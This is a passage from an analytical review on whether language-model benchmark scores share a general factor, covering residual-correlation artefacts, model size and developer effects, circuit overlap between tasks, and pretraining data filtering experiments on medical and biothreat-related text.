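Krakauer also describes a "great rotation", a change in how much each benchmark contributes to the factor. When DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, entered the five-benchmark sample, the direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees. This is a small turn, which would change each weight by about 0.05 if all five were equal at 0.447. It is also due to this one model, since removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the component by 5.6 degrees.

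### Whether models trade one skill for another

Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction would have produced a mean close to −0.25 even without such trade-offs.

The reason is that the weights on the first component were nearly equal, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is 4 points above its average on one test must be 4 points below it in total on the other four, or 1 point on each. In general, a model's five remainders must add up to zero. If each remainder has a variance of *v* and each pair has a covariance of *c*, the variance of their sum is

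5*v* + 20*c* = 0

so *c* = −*v*/4, and the correlation is −1/4. For *K* tests it is −1/(*K* − 1). This is exact only when the weights and the variances of the remainders are equal, which explains why Krakauer's value differs slightly from −0.25.

If one ability plus random noise determined every score, subtracting the first component would leave five sets of residuals with an average correlation of −0.25, even with no trade-offs between skills. Seven negative correlations out of ten are therefore no evidence of trade-offs either.

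Individual correlations can still be informative if they differ greatly from −0.25. The remainders correlated at 0.59 for MATH and GPQA Diamond and at 0.53 for GSM8K and HumanEval, but at −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Some models were therefore relatively better at hard science and competition mathematics, and others at school mathematics and writing short programs. Krakauer suggests that the transformer, the standard design for language models, handles the two kinds of task differently.

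Differences in test difficulty could produce the same pattern. The strongest models had little room left to improve on GSM8K, so they could pull ahead of the others only on harder tests such as GPQA Diamond. They would then look weak at school mathematics relative to their own averages. The easy and hard tests in the quantization example showed the same pattern, even though every model learned the same quanta in the same order.

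Krakauer's own analysis without the time trend also counts against a real trade-off. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was the lowest of the ten, but it was still positive, at 0.47. Models that were unusually good at one for their release date tended to be good at the other as well.

Krakauer also argues that the negative correlations are stable, because four of the six pairs among four benchmarks had the same sign in two different periods, all of them negative. But with four benchmarks, the subtraction forces the average correlation towards −1/3, so most pairs would be negative in both periods anyway.

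### Model size and compute

Burnell and colleagues correlated their three factors with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The correlation was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling, so size is associated with 49% of the variance in comprehension and about a quarter in each of the others. They found no clear link with the number of training tokens, but that number hardly varied in their sample.

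Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor across 577 models, so parameter count accounted for 29% of the variance in the factor. The general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly beyond 30 billion. The rank correlation, which allows for such a curve, was 0.62.

A rough calculation shows how little removing size would do to the correlations between their tests. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81. If size affects a test only through the general factor, a typical test correlates with size at 0.54 × 0.81, or 0.44. Two such tests would correlate at 0.44², or 0.19, because of size alone. Removing size from both gives

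(0.73 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.67

compared with 0.73 before. Parameters are only part of compute, however, since a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of text. Removing compute could lower the correlation further.

Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed "observational scaling laws", which predict a model's performance from its scores on other benchmarks instead of from its size or compute. Kearns reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that, in their analysis of 77 models on seven benchmarks, the first component accounted for about 80% of the variance and the first three for 96.7%. Ruan and colleagues then used these three components to predict scores on more complex tasks, fitting the formula to weaker models and testing it on stronger ones. The predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or the number of parameters.

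If the components did nothing but restate compute, they should not predict better than compute does. One explanation is that developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute, and the formula allows for this by giving each family of models its own line:

component score = starting level + slope × log(compute)

Another possible explanation is that benchmark scores are measured more precisely than compute, which outsiders often have to estimate. The comparison also used three components, so it doesn't isolate the first.

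Kearns tested whether the first component mostly stands in for size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. In his statistical model, size comes first:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis by measures that penalize complexity. It also removed a dominant factor that he said "appears to be a proxy for model scale", and predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

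Kearns therefore has good evidence that researchers should include size in their statistical models. But if size accounts for only 29% of the general factor's variance, as in Ilić and Gignac's sample, "proxy" is too strong a word for the factor as a whole. And if size improves a general ability, including it in the statistical model would shrink a dominant factor in this way, as in the fever example.

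Hardy and colleagues found that about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores went with model size. They also checked how far the effect of size depended on the type of model, the benchmark and the person or group that submitted it. Their measure of consistency is

average slope² / (average slope² + variance of the slopes)

where a slope is the gain in score for a tenfold increase in parameters. It was 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores, which means that slopes typically differed from the average by about 94% of its value. For the general factor, they put the consistency of the effect of size at 0.97. Larger models therefore had more of the general factor almost regardless of who submitted them, while the effect on a particular benchmark score was much less predictable.

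### Developers

A general factor could also reflect differences between developers, if some companies make models that are better at everything. The second component that Epoch AI found shows a different developer effect, in which companies favour different skills.

This component gave its largest positive weights to four benchmarks of agentic work: The Agent Company, which simulates office tasks; OSUniverse and OSWorld, which test computer use; and a benchmark based on the factory-building game Factorio. It gave negative weights to two tests of video and visual understanding and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so "Claudiness" could equally describe a contrast between the two companies.

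Epoch AI describes the second component as only borderline significant, and its method may have exaggerated it. Many models lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, those may well have been other Claude models, which would make Claude models look more alike than they are. Even so, the first component was much larger than the second, so most of the variation among these models was in general capability rather than company style.

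Hardy and colleagues estimated that about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores was associated with the contributor (whoever submitted the model), more than they could attribute to the model's architecture or to how its developers had tuned it. But contributor is a poor proxy for developer, because many contributors modify large companies' models and the category also reflects things like missing documentation.

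Neither result settles whether the general factor would survive if differences between developers were removed. A direct test would subtract each developer's average on every benchmark from its models' scores and check whether the remainders still correlate. If they did, models from the same company that are better at law would also tend to be better at programming. This test would not remove the effects of size or release date, since companies sell small and large models side by side and replace both regularly.

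### Tests unlike the usual benchmarks

If the factor only reflected developers working on the same popular benchmarks, it should not predict models' scores on unfamiliar tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This small gap hints that the factor reflects more than shared benchmark preparation, but all of these benchmarks were public, so developers could have prepared for them, and the models covered a wide range of release dates.

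Haznitrama and colleagues made text and image versions of three tests that psychologists use on people, and gave them to ten models from six developers. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker infers the rule behind a grid of shapes and fills in the missing one. In a test of spatial working memory, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without returning to boxes already ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning and must work out the new rule from feedback.

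A model's average across these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.97. All ten models came out in 2025, so release date probably explains little of the correlation. This is the best evidence so far that the general factor extends to tests that developers were unlikely to have targeted, although both averages could reflect how much compute went into each model.

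Scores on the image version of the matrices did not follow the factor. They correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average but at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. Only six models had scores on both the image matrices and ARC-AGI-2. This pattern might mean that reasoning about pictures is a separate ability. The test may also partly measure how well a model reads an image, since most models did worse with pictures than with text, whereas humans found the pictures easier.

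The correlation may also be weak because of noisy scores and a small sample. Haznitrama and colleagues ran the matrices test only once, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning on it for two models that kept exceeding the output limit. If the correlation rests on the same ten models, its plausible range runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, which includes a fairly strong link. Image scores could also vary widely between identical runs. On the easier picture version of the memory test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Noise of that size would weaken a correlation even if both tests measured the same ability.

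Krakauer's scores end in December 2025, and the leaderboard that Kearns analysed stopped accepting models in March 2025. Neither dataset can show whether the factor is as large among models released since mid-2026, whose developers have had more time and money to specialize.

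## Whether different tasks use the same parts of a model

Researchers can't tell from benchmark scores whether law and programming use the same parts of a model, so they have looked inside the models. If the compression account is right, different tasks should share many parts. The bonds model implies partial overlap. On the quantization account, scores on two tasks could correlate perfectly even if the tasks shared no parts.

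### How researchers find the parts behind a behaviour

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block then processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Every component adds its output to the vector that represents the token, so all later components can use it.

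Activation patching shows which components matter by swapping their outputs between two prompts. Suppose one prompt reads "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a pen to", which a good model continues with "Anna". In the other, Anna gives the pen, so the answer is "Ben". A researcher runs both prompts and saves every component's output, called its activation. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing one attention head's output with the one saved from the second. If "Anna" led "Ben" by 3 logits before the swap and by only 1 after it, the head helped produce the answer. A refinement called path patching holds most later components fixed to isolate the head's direct effect on one chosen part of the model.

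Patching needs a separate run for each component, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once:

score = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient

Here the gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activation. If the swap would raise a neuron's activation by 0.5 and the gradient is −2, the estimated effect is −1. The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient is near zero at the starting point. The integrated-gradients method reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching instead changes how the gradient passes through some of the model's operations.

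All these methods miss parts that work the same way on both prompts. A neuron that only helped the model read English would have the same activation each time and score zero, even though both answers depend on it. Correlations between benchmarks also miss skills that every model has.

Researchers check whether a circuit matters by removing it (ablation), for example by setting its activations to zero, and testing the model again. Removing any large part of a model hurts its performance, so they also remove a random set of parts of the same size and kinds for comparison. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 20% without the circuit, and 70% without the random set. Removing the circuit then lowers accuracy by 50 points more than removing the random set. The model may still need the circuit for every task, which researchers can check by testing it on other tasks without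 the circuit.

### Two tasks with mostly the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. In one task, the model had to name the person who receives something, as in the pen example. In the other, the prompt listed three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them.

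The model solved the first task in three steps. Some heads detected that one name occurred twice, "inhibition" heads passed on a signal to ignore that name, and "mover" heads copied the remaining name into the answer. On the colour task, similar early heads detected that the object in the question had appeared before. "Content gatherer" heads passed on the identity of that object, and mover heads copied its colour.

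Of the 32 attention heads that were among the most important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. Three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes the wrong name less likely, were important only for the first task, and three content gatherers were important only for the second.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This intervention isn't a way to improve the model, because the experimenter has to know the answer. But it is good evidence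 that the two tasks share a subskill, choosing among alternatives in the prompt, and the heads that carry it out.

The 78% is probably not typical, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task for its apparent similarity to the name task. They examined another task in which the model had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one. Of the 18 components in that circuit, only 3 belonged to the circuit for names and 4 to the circuit for colours. The circuit for a task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with both. The main comparison also left out MLP blocks.

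The overlap seemed to shrink in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for the name and colour tasks, and in GPT-2 XL none were. However, five of XL's top heads for names behaved the same way on the colour task, though they were not among the most important there. This roughly fits the compression account, since a small model has to reuse its parts and a large one has room for several that do the same job. This was only a preliminary check on one pair of tasks.

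### Components and neurons give different answers

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

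For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they picked the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts they picked in at least half of the examples. They did this first with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) and then with single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They then removed each circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task.

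The table gives the results for integrated gradients, with those for relevance patching in brackets. Overlap is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's important parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% (78.4%) | 3.9% (4.5%) |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points (5.4) | 29.4 points (26.8) |
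| Average overlap between the circuits of two tasks | 0.56 (about 0.38) | 0.12 or less |

Component circuits are consistent, since mostly the same components matter from one example to the next, but they are barely specific to their tasks. Removing one task's circuit hurt another task nearly as much as removing that other task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they contain only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the neurons is about 24,000 per example, but on average only 2,242 recurred in at least half of a task's examples.

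The component result is less surprising than it sounds. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit found with integrated gradients consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model that has lost that many is unlikely to be good at any task. The random control also can't have worked as intended in this case, because it needed 24 other MLP blocks and only two were left.

Relevance patching selected fewer blocks, but removing its component circuits reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random sets. The extra loss averaged 11% of the original accuracy, compared with 56% for integrated gradients. For relevance patching, the extra loss was 5.4 percentage points and came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was close to zero. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with their averages instead of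 zeros, so the method of removal doesn't explain the contrast between components and neurons.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the integrated-gradients circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each circuit contained roughly 16 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. Randomly chosen sets of these sizes would have only about three blocks in common, so chance does not explain the overlap. Li and Subramani did not examine what the shared blocks do, but suggest that they may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later parts of the model can use.

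The other three were attention heads, and their roles looked general. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, which often means a head is idle. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, concentrating on what the task was about, such as the digits in addition, the names in the names task, or the words "true" and "false" in logic. The third divided its attention between the marker and the prompt. The second head is the most plausible candidate for a shared subskill, perhaps finding the relevant words.

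Circuits were generally not specific to their tasks, but addition's was an exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. The components in addition's circuit but not the other task's accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, removing such components reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

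The two attribution methods also identified largely different components as important. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with an average of 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Even with a single method, circuits vary with the wording of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for variants of the same task, counting connections between components rather than the components themselves. An overlap of 0.56 between two tasks is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how much circuits for the same task overlap.

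### Related tasks in larger models

The models in that study were small, and six tasks are too few to show whether related tasks share more parts of a model than unrelated ones do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks belonged to four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

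For each task, Han and colleagues identified the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. On average, these sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative version of each problem and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

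| Domain of the task whose neurons they disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The domains might separate only because their texts use different words. Han and colleagues partly address this by testing GPT-2, which could represent the words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division in GPT-2 between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning.

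This is the best evidence that tasks in different domains depend on mostly but not entirely separate neurons. Two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so 3.0% is about sixty times what chance would produce. The overlap is this high partly because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and later layers. Removing language neurons has little effect on reasoning, but attribution scores can't detect neurons that do the same work on both versions of a problem. The language neurons here are therefore those that decide, for example, between a singular and a plural verb. A model that couldn't read at all would presumably fail the reasoning tasks too.

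The degree of sharing also depends on the kind of neuron. *RACE* (2026), which proposes a way to rank neurons by how consistently they function, compared the top 1% for mathematics, code and general text. The overlap across all three was 26.4% for neurons in the attention layers and 8.5% for those in the MLP blocks. Attention moves information around and MLP blocks do much of the processing, so different subjects would plausibly share more attention neurons than MLP neurons.

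### Features shared across languages and prompts

Because of superposition, a single neuron can help represent several unrelated features. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with such features in place of neurons. Removing a task's own feature circuit reduced its accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy, about the same as the 29.7% for neurons. The features were somewhat more consistent than neurons. On average, 17.3% of an example's important features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where the share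 rose from 4% to 41%.

The clearest sharing of features is between languages. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude uses some of the same features for English, French and Chinese. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in his summary that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. According to the blogger ht0324's review, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, language-specific features were often near the input and output, while shared ones were often in the middle layers. Haiku also had more language-independent features than smaller models.

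A larger model may learn that "small" and the French "petit" mean the same thing, while a smaller one has only learned which words tend to follow each. Larger models may therefore share more in some cases, which doesn't fit the simple idea that small models are forced to share parts between tasks and large ones are not.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether this sharing depends on the training data by training models on different mixtures of languages. The models formed shared representations and used consistent circuits for equivalent questions, even when the data contained no English or had no dominant language to translate into. The mixture still influenced the representations.

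*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 540 features specific to one language among two million in Llama 3.2 1B. The others aren't necessarily shared across languages, since some may respond to something else, such as punctuation or code. Features shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

Models also reuse parts when the form of the request changes. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model did the same task when prompted with either an instruction or a few examples. On average, 73% of the attention heads that helped it represent the task were common to both types of prompt. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, also shared many of these heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones.

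A model can easily use the same parts for different languages or prompt styles, because the question stays the same and only its form changes. For example, it can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France once and use it in any language. Law and programming don't share content in this way, so sharing parts between languages is weak evidence for sharing them between subjects.

### When a shared part is a shared subskill

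Two tasks can use the same MLP block without using any part of it for the same purpose. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks with 9,216 neurons each. If two tasks each used 100 randomly chosen neurons in every block, their circuits would be identical at the level of blocks, but each task would share only about 1% of its neurons with the other.

Overlap in attention heads can also be misleading. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that a shared head may respond to different facts in different tasks, and that its output may affect later components differently. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal would bring a model's performance on a task to a chosen target. The sets found for two tasks had heads in common, but removing the set found for one task rarely produced the target performance on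 the other.

Two tasks may depend on the same subskill even if they use different heads, because a model can have several heads that do the same job. GPT-2 XL used different top heads for names and colours, but many of those heads did the same kind of copying.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes a stricter test, which checks whether one task's circuit can perform another task. The test runs the model on task A, leaves only the connections in task B's circuit intact, and replaces everything else with activations from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how much of the model's behaviour on task A survives. If most of it does, the two circuits are functionally similar, even if they share few connections.

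How much overlap researchers find between tasks and whether it supports Thomson's model both depend on the level at which they look. Under this model, if two tasks use the same number of bonds, the correlation between their scores should equal the fraction of each task's bonds that the other also uses. This fraction is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the overlap defined above.

| What counts as a bond | Overlap between tasks | Correlation the bonds model would predict |
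|---|---|---|
| Components (Li and Subramani, integrated gradients) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Top neurons, same domain (Han and colleagues) | 0.129 | 0.23 |
| Top neurons, different domains (Han and colleagues) | 0.030 | 0.06 |

Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If Thomson's bonds are taken to be components, the overlap between tasks matches this figure almost to the second decimal place, but the match is a coincidence. Component overlap ranged from 0.36 to 0.80 across most models and circuit sizes, and the tasks were different from Ilić and Gignac's. If the bonds are taken to be neurons, overlap would explain almost none of the correlation.

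The neuron figures are probably closer to Thomson's idea of small elements of ability, because a block of 9,216 neurons is too large to be one. Taken at face value, they suggest that most of the correlation between unlike benchmarks comes from factors such as release date or compute rather than shared parts. But the top 0.1% of neurons may leave out most of what tasks share, particularly the basics that attribution scores miss.

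### Overlap, score correlations and training

A more direct check would be to test, over many pairs of benchmarks, whether pairs that use more of the same parts of a model also have more strongly correlated scores across models. No published study appears to have done this.

The most closely related study is about personality rather than ability. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. People's scores on these two traits tend to go together, but the neurons for the two traits overlapped relatively little. The neurons for extraversion overlapped more with those for several other traits. This is weak evidence about whether correlated scores reflect shared neurons, because it compares a model's neurons with human scores. The method also selected neurons that respond to one trait more than to the rest, which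 would tend to keep the overlap low.

Training a model on one task may not improve it at another, even when the two tasks share important components. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, where they further trained four finished models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating. When the overlap was high, training on one task could even make the model worse at the other.

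That result fits the view that when two tasks share a part of the model, training on one can harm the other as easily as help it. Training on translation adjusts a component to suit translation, and a task that needed the component as it was may suffer. It is unclear how far this applies to pretraining, where a model sees all subjects mixed together and can learn a version of the component that suits several of them. Li and colleagues also found that the layers that changed most during training were generally not the ones with the most important components. A circuit diagram of the finished model may therefore be a poor guide to where further training will change it.

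Small networks that learn arithmetic show more precisely how the effect depends on what two tasks have in common. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition and then on a second operation. Addition and subtraction can use the same internal frequencies to represent numbers, and every network with a concentrated addition circuit adapted to subtraction faster than every network with a spread-out one. Multiplication doesn't share these frequencies. Networks trained on addition first took 1,800 to 2,020 passes through the data to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 for networks that started from scratch.

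## What happens when a subject is withheld from pretraining

To find out what two subjects have in common, researchers can pretrain the same model twice, once on all the text and once without the text on one subject, and compare the two models on everything else. This is a cleaner test than training a finished model further on one task, which can harm another task that uses the same parts. Leaving out text in this way is called pretraining data filtering. Most people who study it want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but their experiments also measure how removing one subject affects performance on others.

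### Medicine removed, biology kept

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with and without its medical text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because models this small have no dangerous abilities worth measuring, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, neurology and virology as medicine, but left epidemiology, psychology and non-medical genetics in the training text.

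In some runs, Rathi and Radford dropped every document that a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) labelled as medical. In others they worked token by token, so a page about farming could have only its sentence on food poisoning filtered. The model then either read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or saw placeholders instead, a method they call token removal.

Filtering by token makes sense because only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents the classifier labelled medical, about half the tokens were about something else. Dropping whole documents therefore lets a lot of medical text through and throws away a lot of other text. As an example of a model learning from scattered text, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

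After pretraining, Rathi and Radford gave the largest models the same further training on multiple-choice questions, then tested them on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored near chance on these, but matched the unfiltered model in the humanities and in science subjects other than biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology.

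The models also answered commonly searched health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct according to the main text, and up to twenty times according to a figure caption. One filtered model wrote a fluent paragraph of advice that attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. On everyday instructions unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, although that comparison used a single training run.

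Rathi and Radford also expressed the drop in medical ability as compute. They worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical articles. To match the 1.8-billion-parameter filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less compute if the filtering removed tokens and about 30 times less if it removed documents.

These compute ratios can be converted to model sizes. If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, as it roughly does in these experiments, compute grows with the square of parameter count. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute of a 1.8-billion-parameter model would then have about 22 million parameters (1.8 billion/√7,000). The model trained after document removal would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The smallest models in the main comparison have 61 million parameters,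 well above 22 million, so the 7,000 figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

### Why the gap grew with size

Both filtering methods damaged medical ability more in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's scaling laws, loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones.

More compute should not fully make up for filtering if some medical knowledge appears nowhere in the remaining text. Suppose that an unfiltered model's excess loss on medicine starts at 1 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and that the filtered text covers only half of medicine. The filtered model can learn that half at the same rate, but the missing half adds 0.5 to its excess loss however large the model becomes.

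| Compute | Excess loss, unfiltered | Excess loss, filtered | Compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 6.8 | 148 |

The filtered model keeps improving, but the unfiltered model improves faster. So the 7,000 figure applies to one model size, and would probably be higher for a larger model.

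Suppose a filter let through 1% of every kind of medical text, and the amount of text, not the models' capacity, limited what they learned. A filtered model of any size would then know as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained on 1% as much text, and the ratio would stay constant. The growing ratio therefore suggests that the filter removed some medical knowledge almost completely.

Text that the filter misses still affects what a model learns. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so the models must have learned much of their medical knowledge early.

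They also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, share this worry and cite evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, developers of larger models would need more accurate classifiers.

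Experiments on models of 1.8 billion parameters can't settle this, because such models are tiny by 2026 standards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining. They found that the trade-off between durable suppression and loss on the retained text improved with model size, but their models also had only around a billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the scaling result holds for models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

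### What the accounts would have predicted

Withholding medicine lowered performance almost only in medicine, much as withholding French in the contingent world lowered performance only in French. This result supports the summary account.

The overlapping-subskills account explains the results on medicine less well. In the four-test example, a model that never saw the text for test 1 still learned 76% of that test's bonds from the other subjects. If medicine worked like that, the filtered models should have scored well above chance. They may well have learned most of the reading and reasoning that medical exams need, but a model that doesn't know which drug treats an infection can't work out the answer by reasoning. This is the pattern for composite skills, where one missing part is enough to fail the task.

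The composite-skills account also explains why the model retained its biology knowledge, since medicine depends on biology more than the other way round. The quantization account predicts that filtering removes a subject's specialized facts more easily than its basics. On the compression account, the outcome depends on whether other text can teach the features that medicine shares with biology, and in this case other text apparently could.

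The small loss in biology fits any account with some sharing between subjects. But the classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and mistakes are most likely where the two subjects overlap, so some of the text it removed must have been biology. A strict supporter of the summary account could attribute the whole loss to that missing text, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from sharing.

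Some broad knowledge of medicine survived filtering. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from others. It worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as models grew. In the small models they tested, however, filtering by token made it much harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. They suggest that a model can recognize medicine simply as the kind of text it was not trained on.

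### Removing knowledge related to biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a similar experiment on a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out documents related to biological threats, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

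The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. Many of these were probably harmless. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it caught was irrelevant. The weaker filter used the same list in the main phase. In a final phase, about a tenth of the training, it also used a classifier that let harmless documents back in. All the models trained on the same total number of tokens.

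| Filter | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, each answer scored separately | MMLU | Predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 47% |
| Stronger | 35% | 24% | 43% | 47% |
| Weaker | 34% | 27% | 45% | 54% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. When the model judged each answer separately, filtering lowered its score to about that level. When it was given all the options together, it kept at least half of its lead over guessing. An earlier check had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but a model can still use some general biology and test-taking skill to rule out bad options. This remaining ability came from text on other subjects, as the overlapping-subskills account predicts.

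O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false documents about the withheld subject into the final phase of training, expecting them to suppress the model's knowledge further. Instead, scores on the threat-related questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the model the field's vocabulary and concepts, which helped it pick plausible answers.

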